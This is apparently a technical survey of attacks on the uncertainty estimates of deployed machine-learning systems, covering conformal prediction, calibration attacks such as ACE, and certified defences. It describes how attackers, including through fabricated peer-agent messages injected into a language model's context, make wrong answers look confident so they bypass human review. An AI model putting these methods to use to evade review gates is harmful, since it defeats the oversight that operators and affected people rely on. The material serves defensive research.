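# Attacks on the uncertainty estimates of deployed AI systems: what the attacker controls and what the defender can know

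## How deployed systems use uncertainty estimates, and what a threat model specifies

Many machine-learning systems attach to each output an estimate of how reliable it is. A program that reads X-rays may report a diagnosis with a confidence of 0.93, and a language model that answers multiple-choice questions may return two plausible options instead of one. Producing these estimates is called uncertainty quantification. In deployed systems, software or a person uses the estimate to decide what to do with the output, accepting it when the uncertainty is low and otherwise withholding it or asking a human to review it.

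An attack on an uncertainty estimate is an attempt to make that estimate misleading. Earlier research on adversarial inputs focused on attacks that change the answer, such as slightly altering an image so that a classifier mislabels it. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, described an attacker who aims to manipulate the uncertainty, whether or not the prediction is correct. In one of their examples, a doctor uses the uncertainty of a computed tumour outline to decide where to put extra effort, and an attacker who inflates that uncertainty wastes the doctor's time. In another, a police unit monitors crowd counts computed from surveillance video. If an attacker lowers the reported uncertainty, officers may trust a count that is far too low because of bad lighting.

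The usual way to fix a misleading uncertainty estimate is to refit it to data with known answers. Against an attacker, whether this works depends on what the attacker can change and see, and on what the defender knows when refitting.

### From a model's output to an action

The uncertainty layer is the part of a system that turns model outputs into a confidence score or a set of answers and passes the result to a decision rule. For example, a language model answering a question with four options might assign probability 0.55 to the correct option and 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 to the others. The layer converts each probability into a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse a candidate answer fits the model's output. A common choice is one minus the probability, so the correct option scores 0.45. The layer then compares each score with a threshold that the operator computed in advance. If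 the threshold is 0.58, the options with a probability of at least 0.42 form the prediction set, which here contains only the correct option. The set then goes to the gate, a rule that acts automatically when uncertainty is low and otherwise abstains or escalates to a human. A simple gate acts on sets with a single member and escalates all larger ones, so here the system commits its answer without human review.

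The 0.55 and the 0.42 come from an illustration in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026). It introduces an attack that leaves the question, the model's weights and the threshold unchanged but adds fabricated messages from other AI agents, all asserting the same wrong answer. Once the model has read the messages, the correct option falls to 0.25 and the wrong one rises to 0.70. The prediction set again has one member, now the wrong answer, and the gate acts on it.

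Some systems don't use a prediction set and instead act only when a single confidence score is high enough, for instance 0.9 or above. This rule makes sense only if the score is well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches observed frequency. Of 1,000 answers with confidence 0.8, about 800 should be right. Calibration also means fitting a score or a threshold to held-out labelled data, called the calibration set. Neural networks often need this step. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration got worse even as classification error fell, and recommended a simple correction called temperature scaling.

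*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives the method's exact form. It raises each class probability p to a power β > 0 and divides by the sum, so the new probability of class k is p_k^β / Σ_j p_j^β. With β = 0.5, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The engineer chooses the β that minimises the average negative log-probability of the correct labels on the calibration set. Fitting this one parameter is easy, but if the model makes no mistakes on the calibration set, which can happen merely because the set is small, the fit raises β without limit and pushes the model's confidence towards 1. Mattei and Loureiro mention forbidding values of β above 1 as one safeguard.

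Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes. It changes how often a confidence gate acts but not which answer the model gives, so accuracy stays the same even if β is badly fitted or someone has tampered with it.

### A conformal threshold from nine scores

Temperature scaling improves confidence estimates but gives no guarantee for a calibration set of a given size. Split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues first described in 2002, provides one. Angelopoulos and Bates explain the procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), and a toy example is enough to show all of it.

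The operator sets aside nine questions with known answers that were not used in training. The operator runs the model on each question and records a score, which is one minus the probability the model gives the correct answer. In increasing order, the scores are 0.04, 0.09, 0.15, 0.21, 0.28, 0.36, 0.47, 0.58 and 0.83. The operator wants prediction sets that contain the correct answer at least 80% of the time, so the tolerated error rate is α = 0.2. The threshold is the calibration score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration questions. Here the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.58, the threshold used in the example above. For a new question, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is at most 0.58.

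A higher target lets more answers into the set. At 90%, the rule picks the ninth score, 0.83, and keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.17. Any higher target, such as 95%, requires a tenth score, but nine examples give only nine scores, so the set has to include every possible answer.

Write X for the new question, Y for its correct answer and C(X) for the prediction set. The guarantee is then

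1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper bound also requires that no two scores tie. The lower bound holds for any model, including a very bad one. With a bad model the sets simply grow until they are useless.

The guarantee's one assumption about the data is that calibration and test items are exchangeable, which means that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a finite pool. The proof ranks the new question's score for its correct answer together with the nine calibration scores. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains the key step, which is that exchangeability makes the new score's rank equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1 (here, 10). The correct answer is in the prediction set exactly when that rank is 8 or lower, so the chance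 of this is 8 in 10. The argument works regardless of how good the scores are, but it requires that the tenth item have no special status. An attacker who alters that item after seeing the other nine violates this requirement.

The exchangeability assumption has to hold for the scores as well as the questions. In split conformal prediction, exchangeable questions normally yield exchangeable scores because the score is a fixed function once training is over (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). With fabricated peer messages, this no longer follows, because the questions remain exchangeable but the surrounding context changes the score for the same question. Hu and Su call this change a score-mechanism shift.

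Small departures from exchangeability do limited harm. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage by a weighted sum of total-variation distances. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. Each term compares the distribution of the list of scores with its distribution after swapping the test score with one calibration score. The bound is useful to an operator who has reason to think those distances are small, for example because conditions drift slowly, but an attacker has no reason to keep them small. Each new application also relies on exchangeability, including high-stakes ones. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), which brings the method to radiotherapy planning, states the same condition for its guarantee.

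### Marginal and conditional coverage

Coverage is how often the prediction set contains the correct answer. The guarantee above is for marginal coverage, which is averaged over all items and over the random choice of calibration set, so coverage can be much lower for some groups of items or for a particular calibration set.

First, it can hide an unlucky calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if items are independent draws from one distribution and no scores tie, coverage varies around the target from one calibration set to another, with a variance of about α(1 − α)/(n + 2). The standard deviation is 12 percentage points for the nine scores above and 1.3 points for 500 examples at a 90% target, so this error shrinks as the operator collects more data.

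More data does not fix uneven coverage across subgroups. Suppose a tenth of all questions are hard, and the prediction sets cover 45% of those and 95% of the rest. Marginal coverage is then exactly 90%. Split conformal prediction guarantees that marginal level, but not conditional coverage, which is the coverage within each subgroup. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score used here tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often. An operator can compute a separate threshold for each group named in advance, given enough labelled examples of each. However, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that some stronger forms of conditional coverage are impossible without further assumptions.

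An attacker can exploit the gap between average coverage and coverage within a subgroup. If an attacker targets 5% of items and reduces coverage on them to zero, average coverage falls only from 90% to 85.5%, which an operator might attribute to an unusual week.

The gate also creates a subgroup. Suppose half of all prediction sets contain every option, so they always include the right answer, and the other half contain one option, which is right 80% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%, but the system acts only on the single-member sets, so one in five of its actions is wrong. A coverage certificate therefore does not give the error rate of automatic actions, even when there is no attacker.

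### What the attacker controls, sees and wants

A threat model is an explicit list of assumptions about an attacker, and any claim of security holds only under those assumptions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For attacks on uncertainty estimates, it helps to apply these categories to each step from the system's output to the resulting action.

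An attacker who controls the input can change the item itself, such as the pixels of a scan. One who controls the context can change only what the model reads alongside the item. An attacker with access to the calibration data can shift the threshold, which affects every later decision, and one who can edit the model's weights can change all the scores. In some settings the attacker also influences the outcome that the system is trying to predict, so the true label is no longer a neutral standard for judging the confidence.

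Researchers classify attackers as white-box, grey-box or black-box by what they can see. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute directly which change to an input moves the output most. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer-vision systems, describes a grey-box attacker as having partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, but this access also varies. *FRAME* (2025), a risk-assessment framework, separates access to soft outputs, such as confidence scores, from access to bare decisions. *SoK* (2026), a systematisation of research on colluding attackers, grades access by the number of queries allowed, from none to one to unlimited. A system that publishes its prediction sets falls between soft outputs and bare decisions, because it withholds the scores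 but a large set still shows that the model's probabilities for that item are spread out. Knowledge of the true labels is separate from these levels of access, and many attackers don't need it.

A threat model should also specify the order in which the attacker and the operator act. To corrupt calibration data, an attacker must act before the operator computes the threshold. An attacker who manipulates inputs or context can wait until the threshold is fixed and study the finished system before choosing an attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who can use full knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. The paper also recommends that evaluators pick the best attack separately for every image. If one attack succeeds only on the first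 half of a test set and another only on the second half, each alone leaves 50% of the images correctly classified, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image leaves none.

Few dispute that defenders should plan for adaptive attackers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats a test against an attacker unaware of the defence as a sanity check at most. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers protecting Google's Gemini models from instructions hidden in the material they process, expects an attacker who knows the deployed defence to optimise against it. *SoK* objects to the word "adaptive" because security researchers assume that attackers know the defence and need a special name only for one who doesn't, whom *SoK* calls naïve. An attacker may still know only part of the defence. For example, they may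 know that the operator uses split conformal prediction at 90% but not know the threshold's value. An operator who randomises can also keep the latest draw secret from an attacker who knows everything else.

The remaining two entries are the budget and the goal, and Ledda and colleagues state both in one formula. For an input x and an uncertainty measure U, the attacker looks for the change δ that minimises γ · U(x + δ) while keeping the size of δ below ε. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, which for images often caps the change to any single pixel. Other attacks need other units, such as the share of calibration examples the attacker can alter, and a persuasive paragraph of text has no natural unit of size. The sign of γ sets the goal. With γ = 1 the attacker lowers the reported uncertainty, which is an overconfidence attack, and with γ = −1 the attacker raises it, which is an underconfidence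 attack. Ledda and colleagues class overconfidence as a violation of the system's integrity and underconfidence as a threat to its availability, since users who see high uncertainty everywhere stop using the outputs.

What counts as success is less obvious, because nobody can look up the true uncertainty of a single prediction. Ledda and colleagues judge an uncertainty measure by its statistical association with error, so the attacker succeeds by breaking that association. Coverage would be a poor substitute. An underconfidence attack that puts all four options into every prediction set sends every case to a human, but it also raises coverage to 100%, which an operator who watched only coverage would record as an improvement.

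### What the defender knows, and which repairs count

An attack condition consists of the kind of change the attacker makes, its strength, and the items it is applied to. A defender may know all, some or none of these, and each supports a different response. A defender who knows the kind of change can apply it to labelled examples and measure the damage. One who knows its maximum strength can add a safety margin. One who knows which items are attacked can set a separate threshold for them, though discarding them would be simpler.

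The defender's position also depends on whether they later learn the true labels. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a bank that turns down a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. When a gate uses uncertainty to decide which cases to escalate, the human who reviews an escalated case often supplies its label, whereas an automatic action may produce none. An attack that makes the system overconfident therefore also keeps the affected cases away from the reviewer who could have exposed the attack.

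We call a recalibration a legitimate repair if it uses only quantities the defender knows when committing to it, and if its guarantee still holds after the attacker responds. This is a working definition, not an established one.

In the nine-score example, suppose an attacker can add up to 0.30 to the nonconformity score of the correct answer, as in the peer-message illustration, where the score rises from 0.45 to 0.75. One repair applies a threshold of 0.88 to the attacked questions and keeps 0.58 for all the others. It would restore 80% coverage with almost no effect on clean traffic, but it fails the first test because the operator cannot tell which questions are attacked.

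Suppose that no attack in last month's logs added more than 0.10, and the operator raises the threshold to 0.68 for everyone. This change passes the first test because the operator has the logs. But the attacker can respond by adding the full 0.30, and the correct answer, with its score of 0.75, is excluded again.

If the operator has a sound reason, such as a mathematical proof about the model, to believe that no permitted change adds more than 0.30 to an answer's score, then setting the threshold at 0.88 for every question is a repair that passes both tests. Any correct answer that scored at most 0.58 before the attack scores at most 0.88 after it, so coverage stays at 80% or more whichever questions the attacker picks, as long as the underlying questions remain exchangeable with the calibration set. However, the system handles fewer questions without a human. Every option with a probability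 of at least 0.12 now stays in the set, so the untouched question from the start, with probabilities of 0.55, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, yields a set of three and goes to a human.

Many standard methods for handling changing conditions address changes that do not react to the system, whereas an attacker can. When a hospital begins to admit older patients, for example, it may not know the new mix of cases, but that mix does not change in response to the hospital's threshold. The operator can collect recent cases, estimate how much more common each type has become, and weight the calibration examples by the ratio w(x) = p_test(x)/p_cal(x), a method that Hu and Su credit to Tibshirani and colleagues (2019). If the relation between cases and correct answers has stayed the same, a better estimate of the ratio brings coverage closer to its target.

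With an attacker who moves after the estimate, there is no stable quantity to estimate. Hu and Su make the point about peer messages, whose author can rewrite them in response to any estimate the defender forms: "this is a worst-case problem, not a reweighting one." The difference shows in what the defender has to prove. For a fixed unknown distribution Q, it is enough that P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α when the data come from Q. Against an attacker with a set A of permitted changes, the defender needs

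min over a in A of P(Y ∈ C(a(X))) ≥ 1 − α,

where the defender fixes C first and the attacker may choose a with C in view. An attacker who runs the same script for months without a glance at the defence behaves like a fixed distribution, and estimates made from last month's data will serve until the script changes. Where true labels keep arriving, a defender can also aim for a guarantee on the long-run share of errors over a sequence of items that an opponent chooses.

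The worst-case condition becomes less informative as the set A grows. If the operator cannot state any limit on the attacker's influence, A includes changes that push the correct answer's probability to zero. The only prediction set certain to contain that answer then lists every option, and the gate never acts on such a set.

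## Changing an image classifier's confidence without changing its answer

Researchers first used uncertainty in adversarial machine learning as a defence. An image altered to fool a classifier often sits close to the boundary between two classes, where the model is unsure, so a system might catch it by rejecting inputs with unusually high uncertainty. In 2017 Feinman and colleagues tried this with dropout, which switches off a random part of a network's units. When the network runs many times on one image, with different units off each time, its predictions vary more if it is unsure about the image. According to Ledda and colleagues, the detector rejected images whose predictions had a variance above 0.02. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it caught 96% of adversarial images and wrongly rejected 1% of ordinary ones.

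Carlini and Wagner defeated this detector in the same year, with a success rate of 98%. They pushed the average of the random predictions towards the most likely wrong class. The variance first rises as the image crosses the boundary, then falls as all the predictions settle on the wrong class. The detector can catch an image left at the first misclassification, so the attacker has to keep going until the variance falls. This required a much larger change to the image. A later attack by Grosse and colleagues pushed confidence in the wrong class above 95% while keeping the measured uncertainty no higher than that of the original image.

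### Reversing the order of confidence

These attackers wanted a wrong answer and lowered the uncertainty only to hide it. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that leaves the model's answers unchanged. The attack, called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), makes the model less confident where it is right and more confident where it is wrong. With a good confidence score, the higher-scoring of two images is less likely to be misclassified. The attacker wants to reverse that order for every pair of images.

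Let κ(x) be the model's confidence in the class it predicts for image x. The gradient of κ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it raises that confidence. ACE changes every pixel by the same small amount ε:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇κ(x)) if the model is right,
x′ = x + ε · sign(∇κ(x)) if the model is wrong.

If the step changes the label, the attacker halves ε and tries again, leaving the image unchanged after 15 failures. ACE works with smaller changes than an ordinary attack needs because the image never has to cross a decision boundary. It also does some damage as soon as one wrong answer gets a higher confidence than one right answer.

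A white-box attacker computes the gradient on the target model. A black-box attacker queries the target only for its labels and computes the gradient on a stand-in, which in most of the experiments was an ensemble of ten other networks.

Take a classifier that tells cats from dogs, and four images:

| Image | True label | Model's answer | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
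| 1 | cat | cat | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 | dog | dog | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 3 | dog | cat | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 4 | cat | dog | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The model gets two of the four images right both before and after the attack, but the attack reverses their ranking by confidence. Suppose the gate acts on any answer with at least 0.80 confidence. Before the attack, it acts correctly on images 1 and 2 and sends the other two to a human. After the attack, it acts on images 3 and 4, and both actions are wrong.

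Monitoring accuracy or the error rate of each class cannot reveal this, because both depend only on the answers and the true labels, and the attacker has changed neither. In this example even looking at the list of confidence scores doesn't help, because the same four values appear before and after, and the gate escalates two images each time. The reviewer used to find the model wrong on every escalated image and now finds it right on every one, so an operator who judges the model by its reviewed cases would think it had improved. The error rate among automatic actions would expose the attack, but to measure it the operator has to check a sample of the cases that were meant to skip human review.

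Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each share of images that a gate might accept, they computed the error rate among the accepted images, then averaged over all shares. (Papers on selective prediction call this share "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of a prediction set.) For EfficientNetB0, a common image classifier, the average was 0.069 without an attack. Black-box attacks raised it to 0.185 with ε = 0.005, slightly more than one of a pixel's 255 brightness steps, and to 0.301 with ε = 0.05. Accuracy stayed at 77.67% throughout. Ranking the images at random would give about 0.223, the model's overall error rate, so under the stronger attack the confidence score was worse than random. In the white-box version, with ε = 0.005, almost all of the 20% of answers in which the model was most confident were wrong,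 which is close to the worst possible ranking for a model that errs on 22% of images.

More elaborate estimates failed as well. SelectiveNet is a network that learns during training which inputs to reject. On CIFAR-10, one version accepted 77.8% of images and misclassified 0.67% of those it accepted. A white-box attack raised that error rate to 8.29%. Since this model misclassifies 6.46% of all images, it was now accepting nearly all the images it got wrong. The attack worked slightly better when it targeted the network's ordinary class probabilities than when it targeted the rejection score.

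### An attacker who does not need the true labels

Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that ACE is limited in practice because the attacker must know each image's true label to decide whether to raise or lower the model's confidence. The attacker could use a second accurate model to guess the label, and some attackers don't need the label at all. Someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

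The attacker described by Ledda and colleagues avoids this problem by ignoring whether the prediction is correct. They implemented only the overconfidence attack, and their best method for dropout and ensembles pushes all the individual predictions towards the class the model already favours. This requires no labels and doesn't reduce accuracy. Extra confidence does little harm when the model is right, so the attack mainly does damage when the model is wrong or the image is unlike anything in its training data.

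Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 images from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100, a related set with different classes. Without an attack, a system that rejected the most uncertain images first removed mainly the unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images. As the attacker was allowed to change those images more, up to 8/255 per pixel, several of the methods began to reject familiar images first.

The two papers reach different results on ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. Galil and El-Yaniv used a one-step attack on the ranking and found ensembles more resilient than a single network, and more so as they grew. Ledda and colleagues used a 150-step attack on the variance and found an ensemble of five the least robust of their methods. The attack cut the ensemble's variance to about one millionth, compared with one ten-thousandth for a network trained with dropout.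 Because the attacks and baselines differ, an ensemble may be harder to attack than a single network and still offer little protection against an attacker who takes many steps.

Dropout and ensembles are both approximations of a Bayesian predictive distribution, which averages over many settings of the model's parameters, weighting each by how plausible it is given the training data. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, attack this distribution in general, for regression as well as classification. They give the attacker two possible objectives, both subject to a limit ε on the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′:

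minimise ‖E[g(x′, y)] − G*‖², or minimise KL(π_A(y) ‖ π(y | x′, D)).

In the first, g is any quantity whose expected value interests the attacker, such as the outcome y itself, and G* is the attacker's target for that expected value. In the second, π(y | x′, D) is the model's predictive distribution given training data D, and π_A is a distribution the attacker chooses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. To raise the model's confidence without changing its forecast, the attacker can choose a π_A with the same mean as the model's original prediction and a narrower spread.

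Both attacks work even when the predictive distribution can't be written as a formula, if the attacker can draw samples from it and compute gradients. The gradient of the second objective contains a ratio of two averages, and replacing them with sample averages gives a biased estimate. Arce and colleagues remove the bias by combining estimates from samples of randomly chosen sizes.

In Bayesian linear regression, the prediction for an input x has mean xᵀμ and variance xᵀΛ⁻¹x + σ², where μ and Λ come from the training data and σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome. If x has two or more variables, an attacker can move it in a direction that leaves the mean unchanged and alters only the width of the interval around the forecast. But the attacker can't push the variance below σ², which doesn't depend on x. An ordinary neural classifier has no such minimum, and its confidence can come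 arbitrarily close to 1.

### Four attacks on calibration

ACE damages the order of the confidence scores, while *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) examines their values. The paper's main measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. They designed four attacks that all keep the predicted label fixed.

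The underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up. The overconfidence attack pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 1. The maximum miscalibration attack combines the two using the same rule as ACE, lowering confidence in right answers and raising it in wrong ones. The random confidence attack picks a random target confidence for each image and moves the score towards it. The resulting scores are less extreme and carry almost no information.

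In theory, the maximum miscalibration attack can raise the calibration error of a model with K classes and accuracy q to at most 1 − q/K. The error reaches this limit when the model has confidence 1 on every wrong answer and 1/K on every right one. The wrong answers then contribute 1 − q and the right ones q(1 − 1/K). For a model with 88.1% accuracy on 100 classes, the limit is 0.991.

Obadinma and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 image classifier on CIFAR-100. Their black-box attacker searches by trial and error, querying the model for its scores after each change.

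| Attack | Average confidence | Calibration error | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | – |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 43 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 1 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 42 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | 43 |

The overconfidence attack looks mild here only because the model is usually right. On Caltech-101, an easier set of images, the same attack reduced the calibration error from 0.035 to 0.028. The network was 96.6% accurate with an average confidence of 93.6%, so it was slightly underconfident before the attack raised that average to 99.2%. An operator who tracked calibration error would have seen an improvement, even though the model's remaining mistakes could reach the gate with near-certain scores.

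Unlike the four-image example, three of these attacks are easy to notice because they cut average confidence by about half. Detectors designed for ordinary adversarial images helped less. One that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of normal images scored 99.8 against the standard black-box attack and 90.2 against the underconfidence version, on a scale where 50 is chance. Another, based on frequency patterns, fell from 100 to 70.5. The white-box overconfidence attack was easier to detect, and the first detector scored 96.7 against it. But an attacker who knows the detector can also design the attack to evade it, as Carlini and Wagner did.

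### Why temperature scaling does not repair the scores

On clean images, temperature scaling reduced the ResNet-50's calibration error on CIFAR-100 to 0.034. Under the maximum miscalibration attack, the error rose to 0.643, no better than the 0.606 the attack produced without temperature scaling. The engineer chooses the power β based on how scores relate to accuracy on clean images, and the attacker then changes that relation. In the terms of the previous section, the operator knows everything needed to make this repair, but the attacker can remove its benefit.

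Refitting on attacked images would not help much either, even if the operator could obtain them with their true labels. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes which of two images has the higher confidence, so image 4 in the cat-and-dog example keeps the highest confidence whatever value the engineer chooses. Fitting to the four attacked images drives β towards 0 and every confidence towards 0.5. Those scores are perfectly calibrated, since half of the answers are right, but the gate cannot use them to separate right answers from wrong ones. With more classes, temperature scaling can reorder some images by confidence, but a single number cannot undo a change whose direction depends on whether each answer was right.

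This also affects how to interpret the best defence that Obadinma and colleagues report, their own compression scaling. It moves low scores into a narrow range of high ones, on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right and that most of the harm comes from lowered confidence. It cut the calibration error after the attack to 0.218, the lowest among the defences they tried on this network. But as they describe it, the method keeps the scores in the same order, so wrong answers that the attacker moved to the top would still rank highest. An operator could achieve a calibration error of zero by giving every image a confidence of 0.881, the model's accuracy, but a gate could not use that score to decide which answers to accept.

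A defence called Adversarial Attack Against Attackers came close, at 0.225. It adjusts the model's reported scores to mislead attackers who search by querying the model, so its design gives no reason to expect protection against an attacker who has the weights. Calibration with splines, which is more flexible than temperature scaling, went from 0.020 on clean images to 0.681 after the attack.

### Whether adversarial training protects uncertainty

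Adversarial training changes the model instead of rescaling its scores. At each training step, the engineer searches for the permitted change to each image that most increases the model's loss, then trains the model on the changed images. This is the standard defence against attacks that change the predicted label, but the evidence is mixed on whether it also protects confidence.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on an adversarially trained model and concluded that standard adversarial training gives no significant robustness. Obadinma and colleagues found a partial benefit on CIFAR-100. The calibration error after the attack was 0.431, but accuracy was only 79.0%, compared with 88.0% for temperature scaling. A variant that trained on their own calibration attacks had higher accuracy (84.2%) but also a higher calibration error after the attack (0.504).

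Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their argument starts from a problem with two classes. Suppose the true probability of class A for some image is z, and the attacker can shift the model's output by at most b. Ordinary training with enough data leads the model to report z. Adversarial training leads it to minimise

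−z · log(a − b) − (1 − z) · log(1 − a − b),

where a is the probability it reports for class A, and the minimum lies at a = z − b(2z − 1). With z = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the model reports 0.74. It is underconfident by design, so an attacker who wants to create false certainty has further to go. In the other direction, uncertainty between two classes peaks at the boundary, and a model that resists label changes keeps more images away from it. The derivation assumes that training reaches an ideal equilibrium, and the paper presents it as a guide rather than a proof about real networks.

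The researchers tested 23 adversarially trained models from a public benchmark, measuring the range between the lowest and highest entropy an attacker could give each prediction within the budget. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and, with ten classes, about 2.3 when it considers all of them equally likely. Excluding one model whose result the researchers consider unreliable, the models' average ranges on CIFAR-10 ran from 0.335 to 0.920. Most of the models were still underconfident after an overconfidence attack. In one ImageNet model, the attack reduced average underconfidence from 0.17 to 0.01, which shows how much of the protection comes from confidence scores that were too low to begin with.

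All 23 models had adversarial training, so this ranking doesn't show how they compare with undefended models. Models that resisted label changes did not always resist changes to their confidence. One CIFAR-10 model, with a respectable 63.9% accuracy under attacks on its labels, had the widest entropy range of all. The researchers also tested how well this model's uncertainty separated familiar images from similar ones of unknown classes. Without an attack, the unknown image received the higher uncertainty in 84% of comparisons. After an overconfidence attack on the unknown images, that fell to 35%, which is worse than guessing.

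The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement with Galil and El-Yaniv. A narrower range limits how far any one score can move, but ACE can succeed by reversing the order of two scores that are already close. If a right answer has confidence 0.80 and a wrong one 0.74, lowering the first by 0.04 and raising the second by 0.04 reverses their order. Tests of this kind also cover only the attacks that someone has tried. A defender who wants a guarantee against every change within ε must bound the scores mathematically, for example by building prediction sets for the worst permitted change.

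## Prediction sets when the size of the input change is bounded

In an earlier example, the operator raised a conformal threshold from 0.58 to 0.88 because no permitted change could add more than 0.30 to an answer's score. More generally, if permitted changes provably can't raise the correct answer's score by more than b, the operator can add b to the calibrated threshold, and the prediction sets will keep their guaranteed coverage against every attack within the budget.

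### Adding the worst case to the threshold

Write s(x, y) for the score of answer y on input x, and q for the calibrated threshold. The attacker replaces the clean input X with some X̃ inside the budget. The clean input is still exchangeable with the calibration inputs, so s(X, Y) ≤ q with probability at least 1 − α. By the definition of b, the attacked score s(X̃, Y) is at most s(X, Y) + b. Together these give

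P(s(X̃, Y) ≤ q + b) ≥ P(s(X, Y) ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

The limit b applies to each input separately, so it makes no difference how the attacker chooses X̃, even if they know the threshold, the calibration data and the correct answer.

In the nine-score example, b = 0.12 raises the threshold from 0.58 to 0.70, so the set keeps answers with a probability of at least 0.30 instead of 0.42. The question with probabilities of 0.55, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 still yields a single answer, so the gate acts on it. But a question with probabilities of 0.50, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05 now yields two answers and goes to a human.

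The higher threshold can also trigger automatic actions. If the model assigns four answers probabilities of 0.38, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.14, the original set is empty and the system abstains. The new set contains only the first answer, so a gate that acts on single-member sets commits that answer even though its probability is 0.38.

The correction also makes underconfidence attacks easier. Suppose the attacker can move any answer's probability by up to 0.12 in either direction. They can lower the 0.55 in the first question to 0.43 and raise the 0.20 to 0.32. The set still has one member under the original threshold, but it has two under the new one, so the case goes to a human. The guarantee limits false certainty. A single-member set with the wrong answer misses the correct one, so the gate acts wrongly on at most a share α of all items. But the guarantee doesn't limit how many cases the attacker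 can send for review.

### Computing the bound with random noise

To apply this correction, the operator needs a proven value for b. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, trace the first method for prediction sets to Gendler and colleagues (2022), who used randomized smoothing. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and averages the model's scores. Two nearby images have noisy copies that overlap heavily, so their averages can't differ much, whatever network produced the scores. Gendler and colleagues use the score

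s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(average of s(x + noise, y)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the attacker moves the image by a distance of at most ε, this score changes by at most ε/σ. The operator therefore adds ε/σ to the threshold, a correction that *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) sets out explicitly. With ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, a threshold of 0.58 on the average score becomes about 0.76.

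The proof uses the exact average, but the operator has only an estimate from a finite number of copies. The original method did not correct for this error. Yan and colleagues added a correction in the 2024 paper, but according to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), the corrected method often returns every label. Later methods made better use of each copy. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) introduced CAS, which uses the whole distribution of noisy scores instead of only their average. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) introduced BinCP, which uses one quantile of that distribution and needs a few hundred copies at most, compared with about 10,000 for the earlier methods.

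*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) introduces RCP1, which reduces the number of noisy copies to one for each calibration image and each new image. RCP1 bounds the chance, over the random noise, that the set contains the correct answer, rather than bounding the score. If that chance is p for a clean image, it is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) after a change of length r. Because this function is convex in p, the same formula bounds average coverage. The operator compensates by calibrating for a higher coverage target, Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ).

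For a 90% guarantee with σ = 0.5, the method gave these results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The second column is calculated from the formula.

| Largest change r | Coverage to calibrate for | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 91.9% | 2.68 |
| 0.12 | 93.6% | 2.94 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 3.74 |
| 0.37 | 97.8% | 4.50 |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 5.30 |
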